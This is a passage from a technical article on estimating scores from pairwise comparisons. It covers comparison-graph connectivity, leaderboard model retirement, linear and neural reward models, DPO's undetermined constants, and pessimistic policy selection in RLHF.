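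Yang and Ma's own bound applies to both the MLE and Rank Centrality. For any fixed comparison graph, it limits the error in every score to order M(log m)^(3/2)/√λ2, where M is the exponential of the dynamic range, provided that λ2 is at least of order M² log m. In the random design with a bounded dynamic range, the bound holds once m q_min is a large enough multiple of log m, but it tends to zero only if m q_min grows faster than (log m)³. Han and colleagues therefore need a weaker condition to show that the MLE is accurate, but Yang and Ma's bound still limits the error in sparser designs.

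Confidence intervals based on a normal approximation require comparisons to be spread more evenly across options. Han and colleagues require (m q_min)², divided by the largest expected number of comparisons for any option, to grow faster than (log m)⁴. This condition can fail when a few options are compared very often, which fits the poor intervals for such options in the previous section.

If some pair has zero probability of being compared, q_min is zero and none of these random-design results gives a guarantee. The scores may still be easy to estimate, but to find out, one has to examine λ2 or the resistances of the actual graph.

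### Leaderboards with retired models

Public leaderboards for language models include many pairs of models that could never have been compared. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses these votes to estimate Bradley–Terry scores. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the platform chooses the two models and changes its sampling as it adds and retires models. If it retires one model in March and adds another in April, visitors never compare the two.

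*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 243 public models on the site between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that the site had almost stopped sampling 205 of them, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected 80% of the proprietary models, 88% of the open-weight models and 89% of the fully open-source ones.

Singh and colleagues argue that so many removals could disconnect the comparison graph. Retirement can't do this by itself, because a retired model's earlier votes still count towards the scores. The graph would split only if a set of new models were never compared with any earlier ones. But retirement can leave few links between old and new models. Singh and colleagues illustrate the danger with two chess players who have no common opponent, though a longer chain of opponents linking them would still be enough to identify the gap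 in their skill.

The paper's evidence about connectivity comes from a simulation of 2,000 battles among seven invented models, not from the site's own graph. The estimated ranking matched the true one when all the models could play each other, but the four weakest models were ranked incorrectly when each model could play only some of the others. The paper describes this second graph as both sparse and disconnected, so it is unclear whether more battles would have corrected the ranking.

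A retired model may still have been compared often, since the retirement rule that Singh and colleagues quote applies only to models with at least 3,000 votes. If we treat each vote as a comparison between equally good models, and the graph is otherwise well connected, the standard error of the difference between a model with 3,000 votes and one with far more is about 0.04. This is about 6 points on the usual Elo scale, where 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1. Connectivity would be a serious problem only if few votes linked the older models as a group to the newer ones.

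Singh and colleagues recommend retiring the lowest-ranked 30% of models in each licence category once the rankings have settled, partly to keep the graph connected. This would spread removals more evenly across the categories, but it would not guarantee enough votes between old and new models. To collect enough of those votes, the site would have to keep some older models active until they had been compared with the new ones often enough.

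Arena, which runs the leaderboard, promised in its reply to mark retired models explicitly and to be clearer about how it retires them. It disputed several of the paper's other claims but did not address the argument about disconnected graphs. It also said it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience.

This policy makes the choice of pairs depend on earlier votes. Fang and colleagues note that statistical analyses often assume that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the scores. Yang and Ma show that their error bound still holds under such dependence if the initial comparisons connect the graph well, with a λ2 of at least order M² log m. Someone can then add comparisons after seeing the results, even choosing pairs to mislead, and the bound holds with the λ2 of the final graph. The theorem covers one round of additions, whereas a leaderboard can change its sampling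 many times.

Two later experiments show how much the arrangement of comparisons can matter for rankings of language models. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) kept the total number of comparisons fixed and spread them evenly over a random subset of model pairs that still connected all the models. With the fewest pairs that can do this, 4.4% of the total, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.613 with the ranking from the full design. The correlation rose above 0.8 with somewhat more pairs. A share of 4.4% implies about 45 models, so each remaining pair had more than 20 times as many comparisons as in an even spread over all pairs, but the extra comparisons did not make up for the missing pairs.

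Yang and Ma used real votes from the site for the 30 models with the most comparisons. They built two designs, each starting from a random graph in which every model had ten comparisons. In one design, they divided the models into ten groups of three and added comparisons only within the groups. In the other, they added comparisons between randomly matched models. Each design ended with 1,650 comparisons, 110 per model.

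The cut bound for a single model is about 114 in both designs, so counting each model's comparisons would not distinguish them. But the median λ2 was 8.0 when the extra comparisons stayed within groups and 95.0 when they linked models at random. Over 200 trials, Yang and Ma compared the resulting scores with estimates from a separate 20% of the votes. The random links gave more accurate scores for both the MLE and Rank Centrality. Because Yang and Ma built both graphs themselves and used only the most frequently compared models, the experiment does not measure how well the leaderboard's own votes connect retired models to current ones.

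## What replaces graph connectivity when a reward model covers many prompts?

A reward model computes every reward from one shared set of parameters, so a comparison on one prompt also gives information about responses to other prompts. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, unlimited comparisons determine all the weights if and only if the feature differences between compared responses span the feature space. This condition replaces graph connectivity. It relies on the assumption that the features affect reward in the same way for all responses, which the comparisons often can't test.

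Without shared parameters, ordinary preference data would not be enough to recover rewards. Developers usually collect two responses to each prompt and compare them once. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that this gives only N/2 comparisons for N responses. On Chatbot Arena, by contrast, 130 language models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model.

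If each response had its own score, one comparison for each of 10,000 prompts would produce a graph of 10,000 separate edges, and no score difference would have a finite estimate. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, according to Lambert. Rankings like these turn each edge into a small complete graph, but they don't connect responses to different prompts. With separate scores, we also couldn't score a new response, which is the purpose of a reward model.

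### One set of weights for every response

In the simplest case, a list of numbers φ(x, y) describes response y to prompt x. These features could be the activations in the last layer of a language model. The reward is θ'φ(x, y), where θ contains one weight per feature. For a comparison between y₁ and y₂, let z = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂). The Bradley–Terry model then gives

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ'z)).

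This is logistic regression on the feature differences, as Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) note in *Reviving The Classics*. The idea of replacing separate scores with a weighted sum of features goes back to a 1973 paper by Springall.

Suppose we change the weights from θ to θ + v. The choice probabilities stay the same exactly when v'z = 0 for every compared pair. To check this for all pairs at once, we can form the matrix

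Z = (1/n) Σ zz',

with the sum running over the n comparisons. Then v'Zv is the average of (v'z)², which is zero only if v changes none of the compared reward differences. Unlimited data on the same pairs therefore determine all the weights exactly when v'Zv is positive for every non-zero v, or in other words when Z is nonsingular. If the order of the two responses in each pair is random, the feature differences average zero and Z is their covariance matrix.

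The Fisher information matrix for the weights is Σ p(1 − p)zz'. With many comparisons, its inverse approximates the covariance matrix of the estimated weights.

The Laplacian is a special case of Z. If each option has its own feature, equal to 1 for that option and 0 for all others, then each weight is the score of one option. A comparison between i and j then adds zz' to the Laplacian, so Z equals L/n. Its smallest eigenvalue is always zero, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the comparison probabilities, and its second-smallest is λ2(L/n).

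We don't need all the weights to compare two particular responses. Let a be the difference between their features. The data determine the reward difference θ'a exactly when a is a weighted sum of compared feature differences:

- If a = Σ c_k z_k, then θ'a = Σ c_k θ'z_k, and the choice probabilities determine every term.
- If a is not such a sum, some v satisfies v'z = 0 for every compared pair but not v'a = 0. Adding multiples of v to the weights can then give θ'a any value without changing a single choice probability.

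If each option has its own feature, a chain of compared pairs is a sum of this kind in which every coefficient is 1 or −1. Shared features allow the sum to combine terms from different prompts, so two responses can be comparable even if no chain links them.

The number of comparisons needed then depends on the number of features, not the number of responses. A last layer with 4,096 features needs at least 4,096 comparisons. A feature that depends only on the prompt has the same value for both responses in a pair, so same-prompt comparisons can't determine its weight. Changing that weight only changes the separate constant added to each prompt's rewards.

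### Directions that the comparisons miss

Suppose the reward depends on two features, the number of correct facts in a response and its length. If the two responses to each prompt have the same length, the data determine the weight on facts but not the weight on length.

The same problem can arise when both features vary. Suppose that in every compared pair, the longer response has one more correct fact for each extra hundred words. Every feature difference is then a multiple of (1, 1), and the data determine only the sum of the two weights. The table shows two sets of weights with the same sum and, for each set, the probability that a judge prefers the longer response in two kinds of pair.

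| Weight per fact | Weight per hundred words | 100 words longer, one more fact | 200 words longer, same facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

Under the first set of weights, judges value facts and dislike length, while under the second they simply like long responses. No number of comparisons of the first kind can distinguish the two sets of weights, but they give opposite rankings in comparisons of the second kind.

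A feature direction in which the compared responses rarely differ acts like a weak link between two groups of options. Suppose that in 96 of 100 comparisons the longer response has one more fact and a hundred more words, and in the other four the shorter response has one more fact and a hundred fewer words. If the judges' choices are close to even, the standard error of the reward difference is 0.20 for the first kind of pair and 1.00 for the second, the same as if only four comparisons linked two groups of options. For two responses that differ only by a hundred words, it is 0.51.

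A finite MLE also needs a condition other than a strongly connected outcome graph. For each comparison, let z be the winner's features minus the loser's. If some v gives v'z ≥ 0 for every comparison and v'z > 0 for at least one, then moving the weights along v always raises the likelihood, so no finite maximum exists. If Z is nonsingular and there is no such v, the MLE is finite and unique. With one feature per option, this condition is equivalent to strong connectivity of the outcome graph, apart from the free constant.

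If the feature differences are linearly independent, some weight vector v gives v'z = 1 for every feature difference z, whatever the results of the comparisons. A model with enough features can therefore fit every judgement perfectly, and its rewards grow without limit as training continues. Developers prevent this by stopping early or penalising large weights, so the size of the reward differences depends partly on when they stop or how strong the penalty is.

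### A connectivity measure for any reward model

Most reward models train a whole neural network, so no fixed list of features describes them. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, define a connectivity degree that covers this case. Let H be the set of reward functions that the model can represent, and let Δf be the difference that a function f assigns to a pair of responses. The connectivity degree is

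λ_conn = inf E[(Δf − Δg)²] / Var(f − g),

where the infimum, roughly the smallest value, runs over pairs of functions f and g in H. The numerator is the average over the compared pairs and measures how much f and g disagree about them. The denominator is the variance of f − g over the responses on which the developer wants to use the model, taken within each prompt and then averaged over prompts. If λ_conn is close to zero, two reward functions can agree almost perfectly on the compared pairs and still disagree about the responses that matter.

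A useful reference value for the ratio is 2. If the two responses in each comparison are independent draws from the test responses, their mean squared difference is twice the variance, so the ratio is 2 for every f and g.

Pukdee and colleagues work out two special cases. The first has one prompt, a separate score for each of its m responses, and a test that weights all responses equally. In this case, λ_conn equals m λ2(L/n). For the ten options in the earlier sections, it is 2.2 on the complete graph, 0.14 on two joined groups of five, and 0.11 on the path.

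In the second case, the reward is linear. Let T be the average covariance matrix of the features of test responses to the same prompt. Then λ_conn is the smallest value of v'Zv / v'Tv. So if the test responses hardly vary in some direction, the comparisons can vary just as little in that direction without harm.

How well connected a preference data set is depends on where the reward model will be used, as the example with facts and length shows. For the 100 comparisons above, the smallest value of v'Zv for a unit vector v is 0.08. If facts and length vary independently among the test responses, each with a variance of 1, λ_conn is also 0.08. If they vary together exactly as they do in the comparisons, λ_conn is 2.

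### From connectivity to accuracy

The error bound assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct, that the true reward is in H, and that all rewards lie between −B and B. With probability at least 1 − δ, the mean squared error in the reward difference between two random test responses is then at most a constant times

(1/(γ λ_conn)) · [ R + log(1 + e^(2B)) √(log(2/δ)/n) ].

Here γ is the smallest possible value of p(1 − p), as in the bound on the total error for separate scores. R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the reward differences in H can match random labels on the compared pairs. It is larger for more flexible models and usually falls as 1/√n.

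The proof has three steps. First, when R is small and n is large, the average log loss of every function in H is close to its expected value, so the fitted reward has nearly the lowest expected loss. Second, the loss curves upwards by at least γ, so a reward with nearly the lowest loss has a small squared error on the compared pairs. Finally, by the definition of λ_conn, the error on the test pairs is at most 2/λ_conn times the error on the compared pairs.

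As with separate scores, connectivity enters only at the end, so accurate predictions on held-out comparisons don't rule out a tiny λ_conn.

The bound on the squared error falls as 1/√n, whereas Shah and colleagues' bound for separate scores falls as 1/n. The slower rate probably comes from the more general proof, since the linear model's squared error is also of order 1/n once there are many comparisons.

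Pukdee and colleagues then ask how often the fitted reward puts two test responses in the right order. It can get the order wrong only if the error in the difference is at least as large as the true difference, which they call the margin. For any k > 0, the accuracy is therefore at least

(share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − (mean squared error)/k²,

since the share of pairs with an error of k or more can't exceed the last term. Replacing the mean squared error by its bound puts λ_conn in the denominator.

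For example, suppose the margins are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and the mean squared error is 0.02. The best choice of k is 0.43, which guarantees an accuracy of at least 68%. If λ_conn were a tenth as large and the error ten times as large, the guarantee would be only 30%, which is worse than guessing. Doubling all the margins at that error would raise the guarantee to 56%.

These guarantees are pessimistic. If the errors in the example were normally distributed with a mean squared error of 0.02, the actual accuracy would be about 97%.

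### Experiments with sixteen items

Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data. They generated 16 random items and used each one as both a prompt and a response. A two-layer neural network mapped each item to a vector of eight numbers, and the true reward of a response was the cosine similarity between its vector and the prompt's. They then trained a network of the same design on simulated comparisons and measured its accuracy on all pairs of responses.

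To simulate a comparison, the researchers drew a loser from one distribution and, independently, a winner from another. They drew response i, with reward u_i, as the winner with probability proportional to exp(u_i) times its probability of being drawn as the loser. When i and j are compared, the odds that i wins are then exp(u_i − u_j), as in the Bradley–Terry model. The researchers could therefore choose the distribution of losers freely to change which pairs were compared, without changing the true reward.

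In the first experiment, the researchers replaced the rewards with evenly spaced ones in the same order, so that the margin between neighbouring responses was always 0.125. The network learned these rewards more accurately than the originals, especially from small samples and on the pairs with the smallest original margins.

In the second experiment, they made the probability of drawing a loser proportional to exp(α · reward) and varied α from −16 to 16. They call the losers easy when α is negative and hard when it is positive. Connectivity was low at both extremes because winners and losers came from the same few responses. At α = 16, a response whose reward is 0.5 higher is about 3,000 times as likely to be the loser and 4,900 times as likely to be the winner, so judges would hardly ever see the weaker responses. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity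 did not guarantee good accuracy.

Pukdee and colleagues say this asymmetry arises because their bound is a worst-case bound. When connectivity is low, the comparisons can't distinguish some pair of reward functions, but the true reward may not be in that pair. Small margins can keep accuracy low even when connectivity is high.

The third experiment multiplied the true reward by a constant, which increased the margins but reduced connectivity. The researchers then chose the distribution of losers to make λ_conn as large as possible. This raised λ_conn at every scale but improved accuracy only when the margins were large. When the margins were small, the results were too close to random for a better arrangement of pairs to help.

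For a neural network, λ_conn is hard to calculate, so the researchers estimated it by training two networks to agree on the compared pairs and disagree on the test responses. Training can miss the worst pair of functions, which would make the estimate too high, so a high estimate is less informative than a low one.

These experiments involve no human judges and no language model. The researchers also needed the true reward to construct the comparisons, but in practice the true reward is what a developer is trying to find out. The researchers acknowledge this and add that they have no practical strategy for improving connectivity in real data.

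### Chains and trees

An earlier approach kept the graph and added edges to represent what a language model has already learned. *Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) treats the responses to one prompt as nodes, joined by two kinds of edge. One kind represents human comparisons. The other comes from the pretrained model and links two responses if knowing the reward of one would give enough information about the reward of the other, even before any comparisons.

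Each edge has a variance, and variances add up along a path. Qiu and colleagues measure the uncertainty in a reward difference by the path with the smallest total variance. This tends to overstate the uncertainty because it leaves out the evidence from all the other paths, which the effective resistance would include.

They used this theory to compare two ways of generating responses. In the usual layout, which they call chain-based, the language model writes each response independently. In the tree-based layout, it writes a beginning, continues it in several ways, and then does the same with each continuation, so that many responses share their opening text.

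In theory, the tree has the smaller error bound when the possible responses are very diverse and the links from pretraining remain noisy, while the chain has the smaller bound when those links become very precise. In the other cases analyzed, the two bounds have the same order. The tree's largest advantage is of order log n/log log n, which is about 4 for 20,000 comparisons, ignoring unknown constants. These are upper bounds, so the actual errors may not differ by that much.

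Qiu and colleagues then had GPT-4 judge about 20,000 comparisons in each layout for three tasks, trained reward models on the results, and used those to train 7-billion-parameter language models. When GPT-4 compared the final responses, the models trained with tree-based data won 74% of the time in general conversation, 63% in school mathematics and 58% in summarising dialogues.

These results do not isolate the effect of the layout. For the tree-based data, the researchers gave GPT-4 the shared opening as context so that it would focus on the rest, which may have made its judgements more accurate. GPT-4 also provided the training labels and the final verdicts, so the win rates measure agreement with GPT-4, not necessarily with people.

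Pukdee and colleagues' later measure doesn't require deciding in advance which responses are linked, because the set H already determines how a change in one reward affects the others. It also combines all the comparisons instead of using only the best path. But it doesn't readily lead to a conclusion about trees and chains, because that would depend on the model and the test responses.

### Comparing responses to different prompts

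The regression does not require the two responses to answer the same prompt. A judge could compare a good answer to a tax question with a mediocre poem written for another prompt, and z would still be the difference between their features.

Feature differences vary more when the two responses come from different prompts. Let W be the average covariance matrix of the features within a prompt and U the covariance matrix of the prompt averages. The feature differences between two independent responses have covariance 2W if both answer the same prompt, and 2W + 2U if they answer two random prompts. Comparing across prompts therefore never lowers v'Zv and often raises it, and features that depend only on the prompt can now differ between the two responses. In the example with facts and length, comparisons across prompts could separate the two weights if some prompts call for long answers with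 few facts.

The graph of responses remains fragmented, however. If judges make 40,000 comparisons among 80,000 responses and see each response once, the graph consists of 40,000 separate edges, so any benefit comes from the reward model's shared parameters.

Sun and colleagues give a different argument for comparing responses across prompts, which is that judges label these pairs more accurately. Judges make fewer mistakes when two rewards are further apart, and rewards differ more on average when the responses answer different prompts. In their example with normally distributed rewards, a judge picks the better of two responses to the same prompt 67.5% of the time. If the prompt averages also follow a normal distribution and vary as much as the responses within a prompt, their formula gives 72.5% for comparisons across prompts. But more accurate labels are not always more informative, because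 p(1 − p) falls as the better response wins more often.

In experiments with six language models, reward models trained on comparisons across prompts chose better responses than those trained on comparisons within prompts. The experiments used two data sets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. The reward models were trained on 40,000 comparisons, and each then chose the best of 500 responses to new prompts.

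The benefit of comparing responses across prompts depended on how similar the responses to each prompt were. In one test, Shen and colleagues generated ten responses per prompt and compared the two in the middle of the ranking. Training on these same-prompt pairs often failed to produce a useful reward model, whereas training on comparisons across prompts still worked. When they compared the best and worst of the ten instead, comparisons across prompts had no clear advantage but did no evident harm. Randomly chosen pairs had reward differences close to those of the similar pairs, so adding comparisons across prompts may greatly improve training on ordinary preference data. They also report that comparisons across prompts made labelling more efficient when an algorithm chose the pairs.

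The main weakness of Sun and colleagues' evidence is that the judge was another reward model with added noise. That model scores every response on one scale, so it can always compare a poem with a tax answer consistently. If it learned from same-prompt comparisons, even its constant for each prompt is partly a by-product of its training. People may have no settled view about how responses to different prompts compare, or may judge which prompt is more interesting instead of which response is better. The experiments don't show whether human judges would produce the same gains.

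### What shared features assume

Shared features remove the need for a connected comparison graph, but only under an assumption about how rewards carry over from compared responses to the rest.

In the earlier example with four responses, A beats B 88% of the time, C beats D 73% of the time, and judges compare no other pairs. If each response has its own separate score, these results don't determine the order of A and C. Suppose instead that the reward is a weight times the number of correct facts, and that A, B, C and D contain 3, 1, 2 and 1 correct facts. A weight of 1 fits both results. The model then gives A a reward 1 higher than C's and a 73% chance of beating C.

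But the results would be the same if C and D were also much better written than A and B, by an amount worth 2.5. A's true chance of beating C would then be only 18%. Writing quality never differs within a compared pair, so more comparisons of the same pairs can't reveal the mistake. Ten comparisons between A and C probably would, because the model predicts about seven wins for A, while A would have a 98% chance of winning fewer than five.

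The connectivity degree λ_conn does not detect this problem either. It is zero with separate scores and 3.6 with the number of facts as the only feature, which is higher than the 2.7 that separate scores would have on a complete graph of four responses. Adding the quality of writing as a second feature brings it back to zero. Enlarging the set H can never raise λ_conn, because the infimum is then taken over more pairs of functions. A restrictive model can therefore look well connected because it leaves out something that affects the true reward.

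A large neural network can represent almost any rewards for a finite set of responses, so its λ_conn may be close to zero and the error bound useless. Such networks can still generalise well, because training favours some of the functions that fit the data over others. The connectivity degree does not reflect this preference, so experiments are needed to determine whether a large reward model generalises correctly.

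One such experiment uses the constants that same-prompt comparisons leave free, which matter when a developer selects the best responses from a whole data set. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) studied 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated the helpfulness of four responses to each prompt from 0 to 4. They kept the 30% of responses with the highest rewards and averaged the human ratings of those responses.

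The selections made with six open reward models had average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then estimated each prompt's average reward from separately generated responses and subtracted it. This leaves every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but it lowered the selection's average rating for all six models. The three models trained on pairwise preferences lost between 0.15 and 0.33 points, so their constants contained useful information even though the training comparisons did not determine them. A likely explanation is that the features that distinguish good from bad responses to one prompt also distinguish prompts with mostly good responses from prompts with mostly bad ones.

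The information is far from perfect. On HelpSteer2, a later data set, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' rewards but almost none of the variation in the human ratings. Most of the differences between prompts in these rewards therefore do not reflect how people rated the responses.

Ratings can put responses to different prompts on a common scale, which same-prompt comparisons alone cannot do. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on HelpSteer ratings in three ways: with each prompt's correct average rating as an additional target, with the averages shuffled between prompts, and with no averages. The correct averages improved the selected set by about 0.1 points over both alternatives, for models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. *WildReward* (2026) similarly fits a model to feedback from real conversations on one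 scale, so that a single threshold can apply to all prompts. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's test, that model's selection had an average rating of 3.24, within the range of the other models.

The models trained without averages were the most accurate at ranking responses to the same prompt, by 0.8 percentage points at both sizes. A developer who tested only same-prompt pairs would therefore have chosen the models that did worse at selecting responses across prompts.

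## What does weak connectivity do to a policy trained on the comparisons?

A policy trained on rewards depends only on the reward differences between responses to the same prompt, so each prompt's free constant does not affect it. But if the responses to one prompt fall into several components, the differences between the components' constants determine how the policy divides its probability among them. When only a few comparisons join the components, these differences can be estimated only with large errors, and training tends to magnify the errors because it shifts probability towards overestimated responses.

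### From rewards to a policy

A policy π gives the probability π(y|x) of each response y to a prompt x. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy π_ref, which is the language model before this training. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. As Rafailov and colleagues explain, the best policy is

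π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / S(x),

where S(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt multiplies the numerator and S(x) by the same factor, so the policy doesn't change.

Suppose the responses to one prompt form two components. Adding t to every reward in the second component multiplies its odds relative to the first by exp(t/β) and leaves the proportions within each component unchanged. If the components are equally likely at t = 0, the second has probability 1/(1 + exp(−t/β)). With β = 1, moving t from −2 to 2 raises this probability from 0.12 to 0.88. With β = 0.1, moving t from −0.2 to 0.2 has the same effect.

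In the earlier example, where judges compared only A with B and C with D, two sets of rewards fit the data equally well. If the reference policy makes all four responses equally likely and β = 1, a policy trained on the first set gives A a probability of 51% and C 31%, while one trained on the second gives A 14% and C 62%.

A weak link between components causes a similar problem. In the earlier example of two equally good groups linked by four comparisons, the estimated gap is log 3 half the time. If the groups are otherwise equally likely, the policy then favours one group by 3 to 1 at β = 1 and by 59,049 to 1 at β = 0.1.

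### Direct preference optimisation has the same free constants

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) solves the formula above for the reward and substitutes the result into the Bradley–Terry model. S(x) cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. This leaves the loss

−Σ log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] ),

where judges preferred y⁺ to y⁻ and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

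In the tabular case, each response has its own adjustable probability. Multiplying all the probabilities in one component by the same factor leaves every term of the loss unchanged. The probabilities must sum to one, so c components leave c − 1 factors free, as before. A response that nobody has compared is a component of its own, and almost all possible responses to a prompt are uncompared. *C2-DPO* (2025) makes the same point for a single pair, where the loss sets one constraint on two probabilities, which a policy can satisfy even if it gives both responses a probability close to zero.

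Suppose the reference policy makes A, B and C equally likely and β = 1. Judges prefer A to B 88% of the time and never see C. The loss is lowest when the trained policy makes A 7.4 times as likely as B, whatever probability it gives C. The table compares the best policy under two possible rewards for C with the policies that two common rules select.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy if C is as good as A | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
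| Best policy if C is as bad as B | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Gradient descent from the reference policy | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Smallest KL divergence among policies with the lowest loss | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.41 |

The third row assumes that each response has its own logit, and that a response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. Each comparison raises one logit and lowers the other by the same amount, so C's logit never changes. Training therefore produces the policy that would be best if every component had an average reward of zero. That assumption is arbitrary, and a squared penalty on the scores imposes the same one.

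This rule can raise the probability of a response that no judge has seen. If the reference policy gives B a probability of 80% and gives A and C 10% each, the same training raises C to 15% only because judges disliked B, a common response.

*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) traces the problem to a simplified regulariser, the part of the objective that limits changes to the policy. Restoring the full regulariser fixes the ratio of policy probability to reference probability at the same value for every uncompared response. This removes the ambiguity by convention, not through evidence about those responses. Calculating the full regulariser exactly would require going through every possible response, so the method approximates it.

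### What a network does with unseen responses

A neural network uses the same parameters to compute the probability of every response, so training on A and B can also change the probability of C. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) tracked the combined probability of the preferred and rejected responses during DPO training and found that it gradually fell. The lost probability must have gone to other responses, which could be better or worse.

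Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, show how such a shift can be right. Three responses have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and judges compare only the first two. The step from the second to the third is the same as the step from the first to the second, so these comparisons determine all the reward differences. If the second response is better than the first, the unseen third is better still, and both compared responses should lose probability when the gaps are large. (The paper's example prints weights of 10 and 1, which would make the third response the worst. The argument works with the weights reversed.)

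They then simulated 100 responses, each with 16 features, and 10,000 comparisons among 50 of those responses. Both DPO and reinforcement learning on a fitted reward raised the probability of the best response, which was not among the 50, and lowered the probability of preferred responses.

In a second simulation, 500 responses had separate parameters, and half of them never appeared in a comparison. The average probability of the unseen half rose during DPO training, although the data contained no information about their rewards. This result depends on how the policy is parametrised. Plain gradient descent on separate logits, starting from equal probabilities, would have lowered the average. The paper's printed formula for its policies has no exponentials, and gradient descent under that formula would raise the average.

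Good generalisation can therefore fill gaps in the comparisons, but the loss does not guarantee it. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that if the best responses are missing from the data, the loss has no explicit gradient making them more likely.

### Training selects overestimated responses

Even when the graph is connected, a high estimated reward is often an overestimate. Suppose 20 options are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest estimate is about 1.9 too high, and with 100 options it is about 2.5 too high.

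Rarely compared options are especially likely to get the highest estimate. If 20 options are equally good, and 19 have a standard error of 0.2 while the last has a standard error of 1, the last one gets the highest estimate about 36% of the time, instead of the 5% expected if all the standard errors were equal. In those cases its estimate is about 1.0 too high.

A KL penalty reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. With very many equally good responses and independent normal errors of standard deviation s, the average overestimate under the trained policy is s²/β. For s = 0.2, this is 0.04 at β = 1 and 0.4 at β = 0.1. If a weak link joins two groups, the errors are not independent, because a chance result on the link can raise the estimated rewards of every option in a group. Spreading probability over many members of that group doesn't reduce this shared error.

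### Subtracting the uncertainty

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives an example in which the plain MLE keeps producing a poor policy no matter how many comparisons there are. The reward is a weighted sum of three features, with true weights of −1, 0.1 and 0.9. Judges compare responses 1 and 2 in all but one of the n comparisons, and responses 2 and 3 in the remaining one. They never see response 4, which is the best.

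Response 2 is much worse than response 3 but has a 27% chance of winning their only comparison. The table shows approximate estimates for n = 500 if response 2 wins and the other results match their expected shares. As in the paper, the weights must sum to zero and form a vector of length at most 2.

| Response | Features | True reward | Estimated reward | Standard error relative to response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
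| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

A policy that always gives the response with the highest estimate chooses response 1, which is worse than response 4 by 1. More comparisons between responses 1 and 2 don't correct this, so the average loss stays near 0.27 as n grows. The model still predicts almost all the comparisons well, because only one of them involves response 3.

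Zhu and colleagues instead choose the response with the highest pessimistic value, which is

θ̂'a − f √(a'(Z + λI)⁻¹a), with a = φ(y) − v.

Here φ(y) is the response's feature vector, v is a fixed reference vector, θ̂ is the MLE of the weights, and Z is the average of zz' over the compared feature differences z. I is the identity matrix, and the small number λ keeps the inverse finite. The factor f sets the size of a confidence region around θ̂ and falls as 1/√n for a suitable λ. The pessimistic value is the lowest θ'a over all θ in that region.

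In the example, we can take v to be the features of response 3. Subtracting just one standard error puts responses 1 and 2 below zero and leaves response 4 just above it. Judges never saw response 4, but it differs from response 3 only in the second feature, which is also the only difference between responses 1 and 2. Nearly all the comparisons therefore measure the effect of the feature that separates response 4 from response 3.

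The guarantee follows from two inequalities. If the confidence region contains the true weights, the chosen response's true value is at least its pessimistic value, which is at least the best response's pessimistic value because the method chooses the response with the highest one. The loss is therefore at most the gap between the best response's true and pessimistic values, which is no more than twice the best response's uncertainty term. So the data only need to measure the best response well relative to v, and errors about other responses can't push the loss above this bound.

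With many prompts, the same argument applies to the average features of the best responses. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the order of their bound for a given level of coverage. In simulations of the four-response example with up to 500 comparisons, the loss shrank towards zero for the pessimistic method but not for the plain estimate.

When each option has its own score, this condition depends on effective resistance. If v is the feature vector of option j and λ is negligible, the square root for option i is √(n R_ij), where R_ij is the effective resistance between i and j in the comparison graph. The penalty therefore grows with the uncertainty in the difference between the scores of i and j, rather than with the most uncertain difference in the graph, which λ2 reflects.

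Pessimism doesn't solve the problem of a disconnected graph, because the choice of v determines which component the method avoids as too uncertain. If judges compare only A with B and C with D, setting v to the features of A makes C and D look very uncertain, so the method chooses A. Setting v to the features of C makes it choose C.

The theory assumes fixed features and a policy that always picks one response per prompt. Zhu and colleagues say their algorithm may not be directly usable with neural networks, and they see a penalty for moving away from the reference policy as a practical substitute. But this penalty measures distance from the reference policy, not uncertainty about the reward, so it gives little protection against a response that the reference policy often produces but judges have rarely compared.

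### How much coverage does a policy need?

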